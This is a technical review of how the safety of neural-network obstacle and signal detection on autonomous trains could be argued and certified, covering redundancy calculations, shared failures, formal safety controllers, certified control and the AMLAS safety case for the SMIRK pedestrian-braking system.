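The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3. Gleirscher and colleagues consider it strict enough because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train. Peleska and colleagues add that this may not hold for trains carrying dangerous goods, and that these trains should keep a driver.

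A demand is an occasion on which an obstacle is within range or the camera images are degraded. The assessment assumes two demands in 24 hours. It sets each channel's miss rate at 0.04, since published results suggested that neither kind of image processing got below 0.02. If the two channels miss obstacles independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. For three independent modules, the hazard rate is

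(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The same inputs give the rates for smaller systems:

| Design | Share of demands missed | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4 in 100 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 16 in 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules that must agree | 2.6 in a million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules that must agree | 4.1 in a billion | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 2023 paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, less than half the value that follows from its stated inputs. Peleska and colleagues give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ in their later report. The error does not affect the result for three modules, which is calculated directly from 0.0016.

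Gleirscher and colleagues also built a probabilistic model of a module that includes faults in the sensors, the communication links and the voter. They found that these faults matter little compared with the detectors' misses. This is less clear for the three-module system because, as Peleska and colleagues acknowledge, adding modules does not make the final voter more reliable. A voter that failed dangerously once in a billion hours, roughly the SIL 4 figure, would fail about three times as often as all the modules together are supposed to, though the total failure rate would still be far below the target.

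The calculation counts each obstacle as a single demand, although Peleska and colleagues assume that a channel processes about ten images a second. A train that misses a fallen tree in one image may detect it in the next, so a miss rate measured on single images could overstate the danger. But errors in successive images are correlated, so the extra images help much less than the same number of independent images would.

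Six independent channels that each missed one obstacle in ten would still meet the target, with a hazard rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but few engineers would trust such poor detectors on a train. The assumption that the channels fail independently therefore needs stronger evidence than the miss rates do.

### How many misses the modules may share

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Let β be the fraction of a module's misses that the other two modules share. The shared misses alone produce a hazard rate of about β × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

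| Misses shared by all three modules (β) | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |

To meet the target, β must stay below about 0.075 per cent, or one shared miss in every 1,300 misses. This means that no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million may be missed by all three modules.

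The design is much more tolerant of misses shared within a module than of misses shared between modules. If the modules are independent, each may miss up to about 1 per cent of obstacles, so the two channels in a module could share nearly a quarter of their misses and the train would still meet the target. Engineers should therefore put most of their effort into making the modules different from each other.

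Modules can miss the same obstacles without sharing any defect, because some obstacles are harder to detect than others. Suppose 90 per cent of obstacles are easy, and each channel misses 1 per cent of them. The remaining 10 per cent are hard, such as a person in dark clothing at dusk, and each channel misses 31 per cent of those. The average miss rate is still 4 per cent. Suppose also that for any given obstacle, the six channels succeed or fail independently. The probability that all six miss is then

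0.9 × 0.01⁶ + 0.1 × 0.31⁶ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁵,

and at two demands a day the hazard rate is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the target. Almost all of it comes from the hard obstacles. Multiplying average miss rates hides this effect, and buying six different detectors does not remove it.

Gleirscher and colleagues name bad weather as the one common cause of failure they cannot avoid. They expect the cameras to detect it, since thick fog produces successive images without discernible shapes, and driving snow or a sandstorm produces images like white noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, which stops the train. This is plausible when the images show nothing at all. Thin fog is more dangerous, because the rails may remain visible while a grey object 300 m away does not. In the tests on street scenes described earlier, even the best input monitor often missed thin fog.

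### Comparing the pixels that channels rely on

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test to show that the two channels in a module are independent. An explanation method first finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's result. For a lorry on a level crossing, one channel might rely on the wheels and the other on the radiator grille. Peleska and colleagues call channels independent if they base their results on different parts of the image, even though those results will often agree.

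The result for each image is a grid of ones and zeros per channel, with ones marking the essential pixels. After running both channels on the same images, the tester applies a chi-squared test, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that in 1,000 images a certain pixel is essential to the first channel 300 times and to the second 400 times. If the channels were independent, it would be essential to both in about 120 images. If the tester counts 150, the other three combinations (first only, second only, neither) also differ by 30 from their expected values of 180, 280 and 420. The test statistic is

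30²/120 + 30²/180 + 30²/280 + 30²/420 ≈ 17.9.

If the channels were independent, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so when it does, the tester concludes that they are dependent. The developers then retrain the network on other data or change its structure.

Two channels can still tend to miss the same obstacles when the test finds no dependence between their essential pixels, although Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the misses are then independent. For example, a channel that relies on wheels and one that relies on grilles can both miss a lorry covered in snow. The test may also reject good pairs of channels, because two channels that work well must both use the part of the image that contains the obstacle. Their essential pixels will therefore coincide more often than chance would predict, unless the tester first allows for the obstacle's position.

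The test is also of limited use for the hazard rate, because Gleirscher and colleagues describe it only for the two channels inside a module, where the design can tolerate considerable dependence. They treat the three modules as independent because the developers train them differently and use different image-recognition software in each. The procedure does not establish whether β is below 0.075 per cent.

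Counting shared misses directly would be more convincing. Testers would run all three modules on the same obstacle images and record every obstacle that all three miss. By the rule of three, they would need 2.5 million independent images with no shared miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the shared-miss rate is below 1.2 in a million. With 100,000 images and no shared miss, they could show only that β is below about 1.9 per cent, which is 25 times the required limit.

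At two demands a day, 2.5 million demands take 30 million hours of running, the same as for testing the complete train. Collecting images of obstacles is far quicker than waiting for trains to meet them, but the images have to represent what trains meet in service. Peleska and colleagues noted at the end of 2023 that no public image database of railway obstacles existed. They tried out their method, which divides a network's inputs into classes, on a network that recognises handwritten digits.

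### Networks that make the same mistakes

Experiments give little reason to expect separately trained networks to make independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that networks performing the same vision task made correlated errors, at least in some cases. The researchers then imitated different sensors by giving the networks up to five flat views of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to save as much testing as truly independent subsystems would. Because the experiment used digits rather than railway scenes, it does not yield a value of β for trains. It does show that developers have to measure independence rather than infer it from separate training.

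Gleirscher and colleagues recommend a conventional channel partly for this reason. Conventional image processing is not affected by gaps in the training data, though it suffers from the same darkness and glare. Radar and LiDAR differ more because they do not need daylight, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding them to reduce the hazard rate further. When discussing the train's design, Peleska and colleagues go further and call for combining several sensor technologies because none is reliable enough alone. This is hard to reconcile with the same report's claim that cameras alone can be safe enough.

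Channels that use different sensors can still depend on a shared processing step. An object is an obstacle only if it is in the train's path, so the software first has to find the train's own track in the image. If all six channels used the same track finder, and it followed the wrong branch at a set of points, every channel could ignore a car standing on the branch the train will take.

### Three networks for one track

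In *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, Jaß and Thomas (2025) of HTW Berlin tested redundant networks on track finding. They adapted N-version programming, in which different teams or methods produce several versions of a program and a voter compares their results. They trained three networks of different design to label each pixel of a camera image as the train's own track or as background. The smallest has about 500,000 weights and comes from research on lane detection for cars. All three had the same input images and the same training data, which consisted of 8,500 images from a public railway dataset and 7,019 from films of a Norwegian line in all four seasons.

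The quality score is the area shared by the predicted and true tracks, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect prediction scores 1. The two larger networks scored above 0.98 on more than half of the 2,328 test images, but each network failed almost completely on a few images.

The three networks' predictions were combined in two ways. Maximum confidence voting uses the prediction of the network with the highest confidence. It chose the best of the three predictions for 56.9 per cent of the images and the worst for just over 10 per cent. Pixel majority voting labels a pixel as track if at least two networks do. Its result was better than the best single network's for 32 per cent of the images and better than the second-best network's for almost 85 per cent. It was worse than the worst network's for only 13 images, and never by more than 0.01.

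The networks' confidence scores were a poor indicator of failure. The three networks made badly wrong predictions with the highest possible confidence on ten, five and ten images respectively. In a dark tunnel, two networks found parts of the track, but the third found none and reported a confidence of 1.0, so maximum confidence voting chose its empty prediction.

Jaß and Thomas therefore multiply the confidence of the combined result by the average overlap between the three predictions. If the combined confidence is 0.98 and each pair of networks overlaps by 0.95, the adjusted value is 0.93. If one network finds nothing while the other two overlap by 0.90, the average overlap drops to 0.30 and the adjusted confidence to 0.29. They set the limit at 0.56, below which the train should slow down or stop. They chose this value because their curves for prediction quality and availability cross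 there, and did not derive it from a tolerable hazard rate.

This adjustment exposes errors when the networks' outputs differ. If all three networks select the same wrong track, the overlap is high and the train keeps going. The test set is too small to show how often that happens. Even if all three networks had never failed on the same image, 2,328 images would only show that the shared failure rate is below about 0.13 per cent, and that limit is a thousand times the rate the freight-train calculation allows. Jaß and Thomas also point out that most of the test images were easy, that they did not test the improvements for statistical significance, and that overlap does not show which errors are dangerous. They recommend adding different training data and different sensors.

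### Random and systematic faults

The rail standard EN 50129 lets engineers use redundancy to make a system fail safely, but only against random hardware faults. Components wear out or break at different times. If two processors each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about one in ten billion. To justify multiplying the probabilities, engineers can examine the power supplies, wiring and anything else the processors share.

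Systematic faults are design mistakes, such as software bugs. Every copy of a program shares them, so a second copy adds no protection against them. Two different programs may do better, but how much better depends on which inputs both get wrong, and that can't be looked up in a table of component failure rates. When a neural network misses an obstacle, the fault is systematic. The weights are intact and the processor works, but the same image will produce the same miss every time.

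Gleirscher and colleagues accept that the obstacle detector cannot be certified under the rail standards alone. They treat the design faults remaining in hardware and ordinary software developed to SIL 4 as negligible, but they assign a probability to a trained network's remaining misses and include it in the hazard rate. They use the American standard UL 4600 because it allows a failure model to include systematic faults caused by imperfect machine learning.

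This makes the argument admissible, but UL 4600 sets no numerical targets comparable to those of the safety integrity levels, and an assessor would still have to decide whether three modules really miss different obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues also invoke a rule in EN 50129 under which designers need not detect triple faults if each module fails rarely enough. The rule is reasonable for three processors that would have to break one after another, but a single unusual obstacle can cause three detectors to fail at once.

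### The cost of false stops

The rule that keeps the hazard rate low also lets any one of the six channels stop the train. At ten images a second, the channels together make 216,000 decisions an hour. If false alarms were independent and a single one stopped the train, limiting false stops to one in 1,000 hours would require each channel to wrongly report an obstacle in no more than about one image in 200 million. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps only partly, as with input monitors.

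Peleska and colleagues regard false alarms as an availability problem rather than a safety problem. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) instead lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals. The difference matters most for passenger trains, where people may be standing in the aisles. On a freight line, a train that stops for a shadow mainly delays the trains behind it, but if this happens every day, the operator will be under pressure to make the detectors less sensitive.

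A more lenient voter would let the train continue if at least two of the three modules report a clear track. Suppose each module raises a one-second false alarm every 100 hours. The strict voter would then stop the train unnecessarily about once every 33 hours. The lenient voter would do so only when two false alarms overlapped, which would happen about once every six million hours if the alarms were independent.

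The lenient voter also lets more real obstacles through, because two modules that miss the same obstacle outvote the third. With the original miss rate of 4 per cent per channel, the hazard rate rises to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, over six times the target. Peleska and colleagues suggest adopting this voter once better training data have improved the channels. By their formula, each channel's miss rate would have to fall to about 2.5 per cent, which is close to the best results they cite, and the modules would still have to be independent.

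### How strict the target should be

Thomas and Conrad report that published analyses disagree about how reliable train perception needs to be. One detailed study arrived at levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn, which includes Siemens's driverless regional train, accepts a system that fails on 1 per cent of demands. At two demands a day, that is one failure in 50 days of continuous running, over 8,000 times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues allow.

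Human drivers' performance does not settle how reliable a machine must be. Simple estimates suggest that a driver makes about one error per 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding standard for a machine. But Thomas and Conrad also cite a study of railway accidents which found that, even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions because they see the obstacle too late to stop.

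The choice of target determines how much redundancy a train needs. A single two-channel module that misses 0.16 per cent of obstacles would meet the 1 per cent target, and would still meet it if its channels shared about a fifth of their misses. Testers could confirm a shared miss rate below 1 per cent with a few hundred well-chosen obstacles, instead of 2.5 million, if both channels never missed the same one. At a seminar in Munich in December 2025, Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility said that the project's use of a failure probability per demand had caused controversy, according to the abstract in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (2025). Kilian also advised against making the overall design too complex.

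## Train control designs that confine the learned component

Extra channels make a missed obstacle less likely. Designers can also limit how much depends on the learned component. Railways are well placed to do this because they already separate the system that drives an automatic train from the system that stops it when it goes too fast or too far.

### Protection and operation

Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces speed limits and the movement authority, which is the train's permission to travel as far as a certain point. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within those limits, controlling traction and brakes to keep to the timetable and stop at platforms.

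On European main lines, the protection system is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Trackside equipment sends the train its movement authority and speed limits, and the on-board computer calculates when the train must start braking. If the driver or the automatic train operation (ATO) system brakes too late, ETCS applies the brakes. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026) explains that ETCS can apply the brakes but not traction. It can therefore override the ATO only by slowing the train.

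Suppose a train is travelling at 120 km/h, and its emergency brakes take two seconds to respond and then slow it at 0.7 m/s². The train covers 67 m before the brakes act and 794 m while braking, so ETCS has to intervene at least 861 m before the end of the movement authority. It does so whether the ATO's error comes from a software bug, a wrong timetable or a neural network. ETCS works like the monitor in a Simplex design, with the emergency brake as the fallback.

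*ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from EUG, an association of European railways, describes ATO as "not a safety critical system" and assigns all safety requirements to other equipment, such as ETCS. The ATO may drive only where ETCS protects the train. A supplier could therefore use a neural network to save energy between stations without revising the safety argument for speed limits, as long as the network cannot interfere with ETCS.

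ETCS can enforce only the limits it receives. In 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS crossed a set of points at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports that accident investigators then recommended checking ETCS data with testing and formal proof.

### Failures that train protection does not catch

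For *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail, 2025), engineers from suppliers and national railways examined the functions of a future driverless ATO, leaving perception to a separate analysis. For each function, they identified the existing equipment that would catch a failure and calculated how often the function can be allowed to fail. The table shows some of the results.

| Function | Tolerable failures per hour |
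|---|---|
| Determine the maximum authorised speed | No limit |
| Stop exactly at the intended location | Above 10⁻⁴ |
| Manage low adhesion | 10⁻⁵ |
| Regulate traction and braking effort | 10⁻⁷ |
| Start the door opening sequence | 10⁻⁹ |

A wrong speed target is harmless because ETCS enforces the real limit. The doors have less protection. The engineers propose having ATP check that the train is aligned with the platform before the doors open, but this check does not exist yet.

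The designers had assumed that the driving module needs only basic integrity, the lowest and cheapest level, but the analysis could not confirm this. One open question is whether basic integrity is enough when a train catches fire in a tunnel. The train should keep going until passengers can get out safely, but ETCS cannot supply traction if the driving module fails.

The largest gap is that ETCS does not detect unexpected obstacles. A movement authority means that the interlocking has reserved the route and keeps other trains out of the way, but it contains no information about a fallen tree or a person on the line. If the ATO holds a permitted 120 km/h towards the tree, ETCS does not brake, because the authority extends beyond the tree. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists watching the track as a human task up to GoA 2. From GoA 3, equipment has to do it, even though GoA 3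 trains still have an attendant on board.

### Why driverless metros do without learned perception

Metros use tunnels, fences and, in many stations, platform doors to keep people and vehicles off the track, so designers can usually assume that a train with a movement authority has a clear path. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents an image dataset for training person detectors, gives the Nuremberg underground as an example of an automatic metro that needs no on-board person detection.

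Open lines have level crossings and unfenced stretches. A railway could fence those stretches and replace the crossings with bridges, but developers of autonomous trains usually want to use existing track without rebuilding it. The train then has to monitor the track ahead in place of the driver.

Remote freight lines are an intermediate case. Rio Tinto has run unmanned ore trains on a 1,500 km network since 2019, after ten years of work. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) describes the remaining challenge as running unmanned trains on busy lines in natural and urban surroundings.

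### A conventional kernel with learned perception

Haxthausen and colleagues propose a train whose central program, the kernel, extends ordinary train protection and contains no machine learning. Learned components appear only in four perception modules, which detect obstacles, read trackside signals, locate the train from landmarks and watch passengers at the doors. Each module sends the kernel a few values. The obstacle detector, for example, reports whether there is an obstacle, how far away it is and whether the detector itself is working.

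Suppose the train is travelling at 80 km/h and the detector reports an obstacle 400 m ahead. The kernel calculates that the service brake, at 0.5 m/s², would stop the train in 494 m, and the emergency brake, at 0.7 m/s², in 353 m. It therefore applies the emergency brake. Engineers can specify all such decisions in advance and check them by established methods. A wrong report from the detector may cause a needless stop or a collision with an obstacle, but it cannot stop the kernel from enforcing speed limits and the end of the movement authority.

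The kernel also determines how much autonomy the train keeps. After a temporary fault in a perception module, the train can continue in a degraded mode, for instance at lower speed. After a permanent fault, a remote operator takes over, or a driver has to board if remote control is unavailable. The train cannot return to autonomous running until someone resets the kernel.

Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that an assessor could certify freight trains, metros and trams built this way, applying UL 4600 only to perception. Each perception module must pair a network with a conventional channel, because railway image collections are too small to justify relying on networks alone. The networks must not learn in service. In testing, a correct answer counts only if the network reached it for the right reason. For example, it has to recognise a child by size and face, not by a doll the child is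 carrying.

This conclusion depends on multiplying the failure probabilities of the two channels, which Haxthausen and colleagues allow only if both are free of systematic errors. That condition is hard to meet because a network's misses are systematic. Their 2022 assessment also leaves out the calculation of the remaining risk, which Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska supplied for freight trains in 2023. The assessment identifies a possible way to meet the standards, but an authority would still have to accept the evidence.

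### Why high-speed trains are excluded

Haxthausen and colleagues considered it infeasible to assure autonomous high-speed passenger trains, because experiments had tested obstacle detection only at train speeds up to 120 km/h. At 300 km/h, a train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs almost 5 km to stop. In an image from the 60-degree camera described earlier, an adult at that distance would be about half a pixel high. Peleska and colleagues kept the 120 km/h limit in their 2023 report.

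The limit may matter less on lines that are fenced and have no level crossings, as is common for high-speed railways. A railway operator could argue, as metro operators do, that the line keeps obstacles away. The operator would still have to replace the other things a driver does. Haxthausen and colleagues mention that a driver may hear a rail break or feel the train moving abnormally.

### A network proposes the track and a controller checks it

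*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes a proof of concept that must confirm the track is free for the train to keep going, whereas an ordinary obstacle detector lets the train continue unless it reports something. Lecomte works at CLEARSY, a French company that develops railway safety systems. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), a presentation from the International Union of Railways, gives details of what appears to be the same system.

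First, a convolutional network marks the path of the track ahead in an image from one camera. Its developers trained it on 650 images from a train simulator game, and it was about 90 per cent accurate.

A safety controller without machine learning then takes a picture from a second camera and checks for rail edges along both sides of the proposed path. It does not have to find the track itself, which keeps the program simple. Next, it checks that the two lines are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with curves and slopes that a railway could have. It then calculates the distance to the end of the confirmed path. If it cannot confirm a free track, it outputs a distance of zero.

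The geometric check relies on how a camera projects the track onto an image. For flat, straight track and a level camera at height H above the rails, a point on the track at distance Z appears f·H/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. Rails 1.435 m apart appear 1.435·f/Z pixels apart at that distance. For the 60-degree camera, f is about 1,663. If the camera is 2.5 m above the rails, the track 100 m ahead appears 42 pixels below the horizon, with the rails 24 pixels apart. If the network outputs lines 30 pixels apart at that point, they would be 1.8 m apart on the ground, and the controller would reject them.

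The distance calculation is less precise at longer range. At 300 m, a one-pixel error changes the result by more than 20 m. Henon attributes the poor accuracy to the lack of a zoom lens.

### What the proof covers

In the B method, engineers write a specification in set theory and logic, refine it step by step into code, and prove that each step preserves the specification. Lecomte used this method to develop the controller, which runs on a computer designed for safety functions. Such a proof can show that the code follows its specification whatever path the network proposes.

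According to Henon, the main safety requirement is that the calculated distance must always be lower than the actual free distance. For this to hold, the formulas must be right, the code must implement them, and the hardware must execute the code correctly. It must also be impossible for anything but a free track to look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart, which no proof about the code can establish because it is a claim about the physical world.

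The claim can fail if the controller checks only the rails. Suppose a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands midway between the rails, 100 m ahead of the camera in the example. The person would hide the rails from the camera only between about 287 and 312 m, so the controller could confirm 287 m of free track. That distance would allow a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² to travel at 72 km/h. Even if the train started to brake at once, it would hit the person at 58 km/h. Trains are also much wider than the track, so they can hit someone who is standing beside the rails and not hiding either one. The controller could also check the space between and beside the rails, but a clear space is harder to specify than a pair of rails.

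Henon describes the system as a proof of concept and says a product would combine several types of sensor. Lecomte does not address the full certification process and says industrial use requires further work.

### Certified control for shunting signs

In certified control, the network supplies a certificate containing its answer and the information needed to check it, and a simpler program accepts or rejects the certificate. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies this approach to three German railway signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. All three signs contain two semicircles and differ only in the angle of the semicircles.

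The certificate consists of the camera image, the type of sign and a box around the sign. The monitor traces the outlines of shapes inside the box and fits a line through each to measure its angle. It accepts the sign if it finds two separate shapes of similar size and orientation, within 18 degrees of the expected angle. The expected angle is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of the YOLOv8 object detector on 28,283 images, which they generated by pasting altered pictures of signs onto views from train cabs.

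| Network | False detections without / with monitor | Signs found without / with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 / 2 | 58% / 50% |
| Small | 3,545 / 3 | 61% / 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 / 0 | 52% / 47% |

The monitor removed almost all false detections and took only about 0.7 milliseconds per check, but it cannot find a sign that the network has missed. It also rejects some correct detections, which causes a delay if the sign allows the train to pass and can be dangerous if it is a stop sign. The monitor was an unverified prototype, and Roßbach and Leuschel call for field tests before any real use.

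### A shield that knows where the signals are

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined the monitor with a shield against missed signals. They modelled a shunting yard using the B method and ran the model in ProB, a tool that simulates and checks such models. At each step, the software selected a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, and a real network classified the image.

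The shield uses a map of the signal positions. It ignores detections where the map shows no signal, and it stops the train if the network detects nothing where the map shows one. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each combination.

| Protection | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Certified control | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
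| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without the shield or certified control, the train was safe only because it stopped almost immediately for a stop signal that did not exist. Either one let the train move, but many runs became dangerous. Combining the two was much worse than using the shield alone.

Gruteser and colleagues found the cause by replaying runs in ProB. In these runs, the network correctly detected a signal that allowed the train to proceed, which met the shield's condition. The signal then changed to stop, but the certificate checker wrongly rejected the new detection. The shield no longer intervened, and the train passed the stop signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from certificate checks, 80.4 per cent of runs were safe. The figure for the shield alone was 82.8 per cent, and with 500 runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

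These results show that two protective components can interact badly, and that a map of signal positions does not protect against every missed signal. The percentages are not accident rates for a real yard, because at each step the simulation had a 25 per cent chance of changing the surroundings, for example by switching a signal, instead of moving the train. Where ETCS transmits the movement authority, it would brake the train even if the network missed a stop signal, so the problem mainly affects yards and lines without such transmission.

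### Trials and approvals

Current trials start with slow movements. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) reports tests of parking trains at GoA 4. The train stopped for a person on or very near the track. When its perception system failed, it applied the full service brake and could not move again until conditions recovered. In stationary tests, in daylight and good visibility, the system detected people at about 50 to 70 m. With a one-second delay and braking at 0.7 m/s², a range of 50 m allows a speed of about 28 km/h. That speed may be enough for a yard, but a train at 120 km/h needs more than ten times the detection range.

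The Europe's Rail design study *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (2026) describes trains that would run without a driver between maintenance centres and stations, but with a driver supervising at GoA 2 when they carry passengers. Haxthausen and colleagues report that SNCF, the French railway, also kept a driver in its earlier experiments and limited the speed to 25 km/h. *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026), also from Europe's Rail, sets out tests of ATO up to GoA 4 on regional lines.

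In *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) analyse a Russian system for shunting locomotives that combines machine vision, protection devices and a driver. Its single-channel control system is limited to SIL 2. By their model, extra monitoring could raise the system to SIL 3 for more than a quarter of its mean time to failure. The model covers component failures, so the result does not show how often a working network misses a person. Shubinsky and colleagues say experience with prototypes shows that automatic operation cannot be fully trusted to protect a train without an operator.

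None of these results is an approval for a learned detector to replace the driver's lookout. In Europe, an authority would not approve the detector by itself because, as Boucault and colleagues explain, an authorisation covers a whole vehicle or fixed installation. They also want investigators to be able to reproduce the detector's behaviour after an accident, which requires the same version of the network and a recording of its inputs.

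### Whether a network may decide alone

Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland were cautious about giving a network sole responsibility for safety decisions. In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022), they wrote that nobody had yet produced a safety case or obtained approval for an AI system that makes such a decision alone. They asked whether a railway may use a network known to fail on certain images, and suggested that the railway may have to tolerate a certain rate of wrong decisions.

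Braband and Schäbe argue that testing or service experience can demonstrate a tolerable failure rate only at low levels such as SIL 1. For higher levels, engineers need a mathematical model of at least part of the process that generates the data. Braband and Schäbe also require the operating environment to stay the same, which is difficult to ensure on an outdoor railway. Unlike Haxthausen and colleagues, they think working within the existing standards may be quicker than developing new ones.

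CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) is more confident, arguing that with an independent controller, safety "relies solely on the controller". This is compatible with Braband and Schäbe's caution, since the network does not decide alone. But the argument holds only for hazards that the controller can detect, which may not include a person standing between the rails.

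Engineers can specify the distance between two rails or the angle of a sign, but not every obstacle on an open line. The safe.trAIn project (2025) assumes that only machine learning can detect such obstacles.

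## Safety cases for learned components

When only a neural network can do a task, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, developers have to argue in a safety case that it does the task well enough. The safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and breaks it into smaller claims, until each rests on evidence such as a test result. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with separate boxes for claims, assumptions and evidence.

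AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template argument that developers complete for their own system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, but its developers published the code, the images and the complete safety case for its learned component.

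### From "does not hit pedestrians" to a detection rate

In the first stage, scoping, engineers set a safety requirement that the system can meet. No developer can promise that a car will never hit a pedestrian, because someone may step out 5 m in front of it. SMIRK must instead brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is less than four seconds away at the current speeds. A radar measures this time, and the learned component decides from a camera image whether the object ahead is a person. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels 78 m in four seconds.

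Scoping also covers braking when no pedestrian is there. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but judged that the driver could still prevent a collision by braking. They rated unnecessary braking as potentially fatal too, and almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

In the second stage, the engineers turn these needs into numerical targets that testers can check on images. SMIRK must identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy within 80 m, and may miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 m. Both distances exceed the roughly 46 m that a car travelling at 70 km/h needs to stop, which includes 19 m during a one-second delay and 27 m while braking at 7 m/s². If the system first detects a pedestrian closer than that, the car may not stop in time.

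The percentages are harder to justify. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could derive such a figure for detecting stop signs. The developer first decides how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divides this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. If it may miss one sign and passes 200, it may miss 0.5 per cent of them. The developer then works out in how many camera frames the network must detect a sign for the car to respond. Paterson and colleagues arrive at 95 per cent of frames within 80 m, but give no figures for the intermediate steps.

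Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed in the simulator that their system worked with it. They did not calculate it from an accepted rate of accidents.

The effect of a given miss rate also depends on how the misses are distributed among pedestrians. At ten images a second, random misses in 7 per cent of images usually don't delay detection, and rarely delay it by more than a tenth of a second. If the network instead misses the same one pedestrian in 14 in every image, the car never brakes for that person. To limit this second pattern, SMIRK has a further requirement that in 99 per cent of all sequences of five images, the network must miss the pedestrian at most once. A network could meet this requirement and still miss one pedestrian in 100 completely.

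### Data, training, verification and deployment

In the third stage, developers write requirements for the images. Hawkins and colleagues want these to cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. In one of their examples, a complete set of images would cover 16,856 combinations of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. The developers have to identify which combinations are missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

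SMIRK's requirements included pedestrians at any distance from 10 to 100 m, at all angles, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. A script moved each of eight simulated figures through 616 scenarios. The developers divided the figures among separate image sets for training, their own tests and independent verification, so that the network never trained on a figure used to test it.

In the fourth stage, developers train the network and record their choices and the reasons for them, for example where they set the confidence cut-off. In the fifth stage, people who did not develop the network test it on images that the developers have not seen, or prove properties of it. Engineers from a different company did this for SMIRK. In the sixth stage, the developers install the network in the complete system, test it in realistic scenarios and plan how the system will detect and handle the network's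 expected errors.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its template argument assumes that the hazard analysis and the component's requirements are correct, and Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input. An AMLAS argument can therefore be flawless even if one of these is wrong.

### SMIRK's test results

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads with clear markings, in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands upright and either keeps still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the safety case contains 34 separate documents, data sets and other items.

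The independent testers used 208,884 images. The table shows the results for the network alone and with its input monitor, a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
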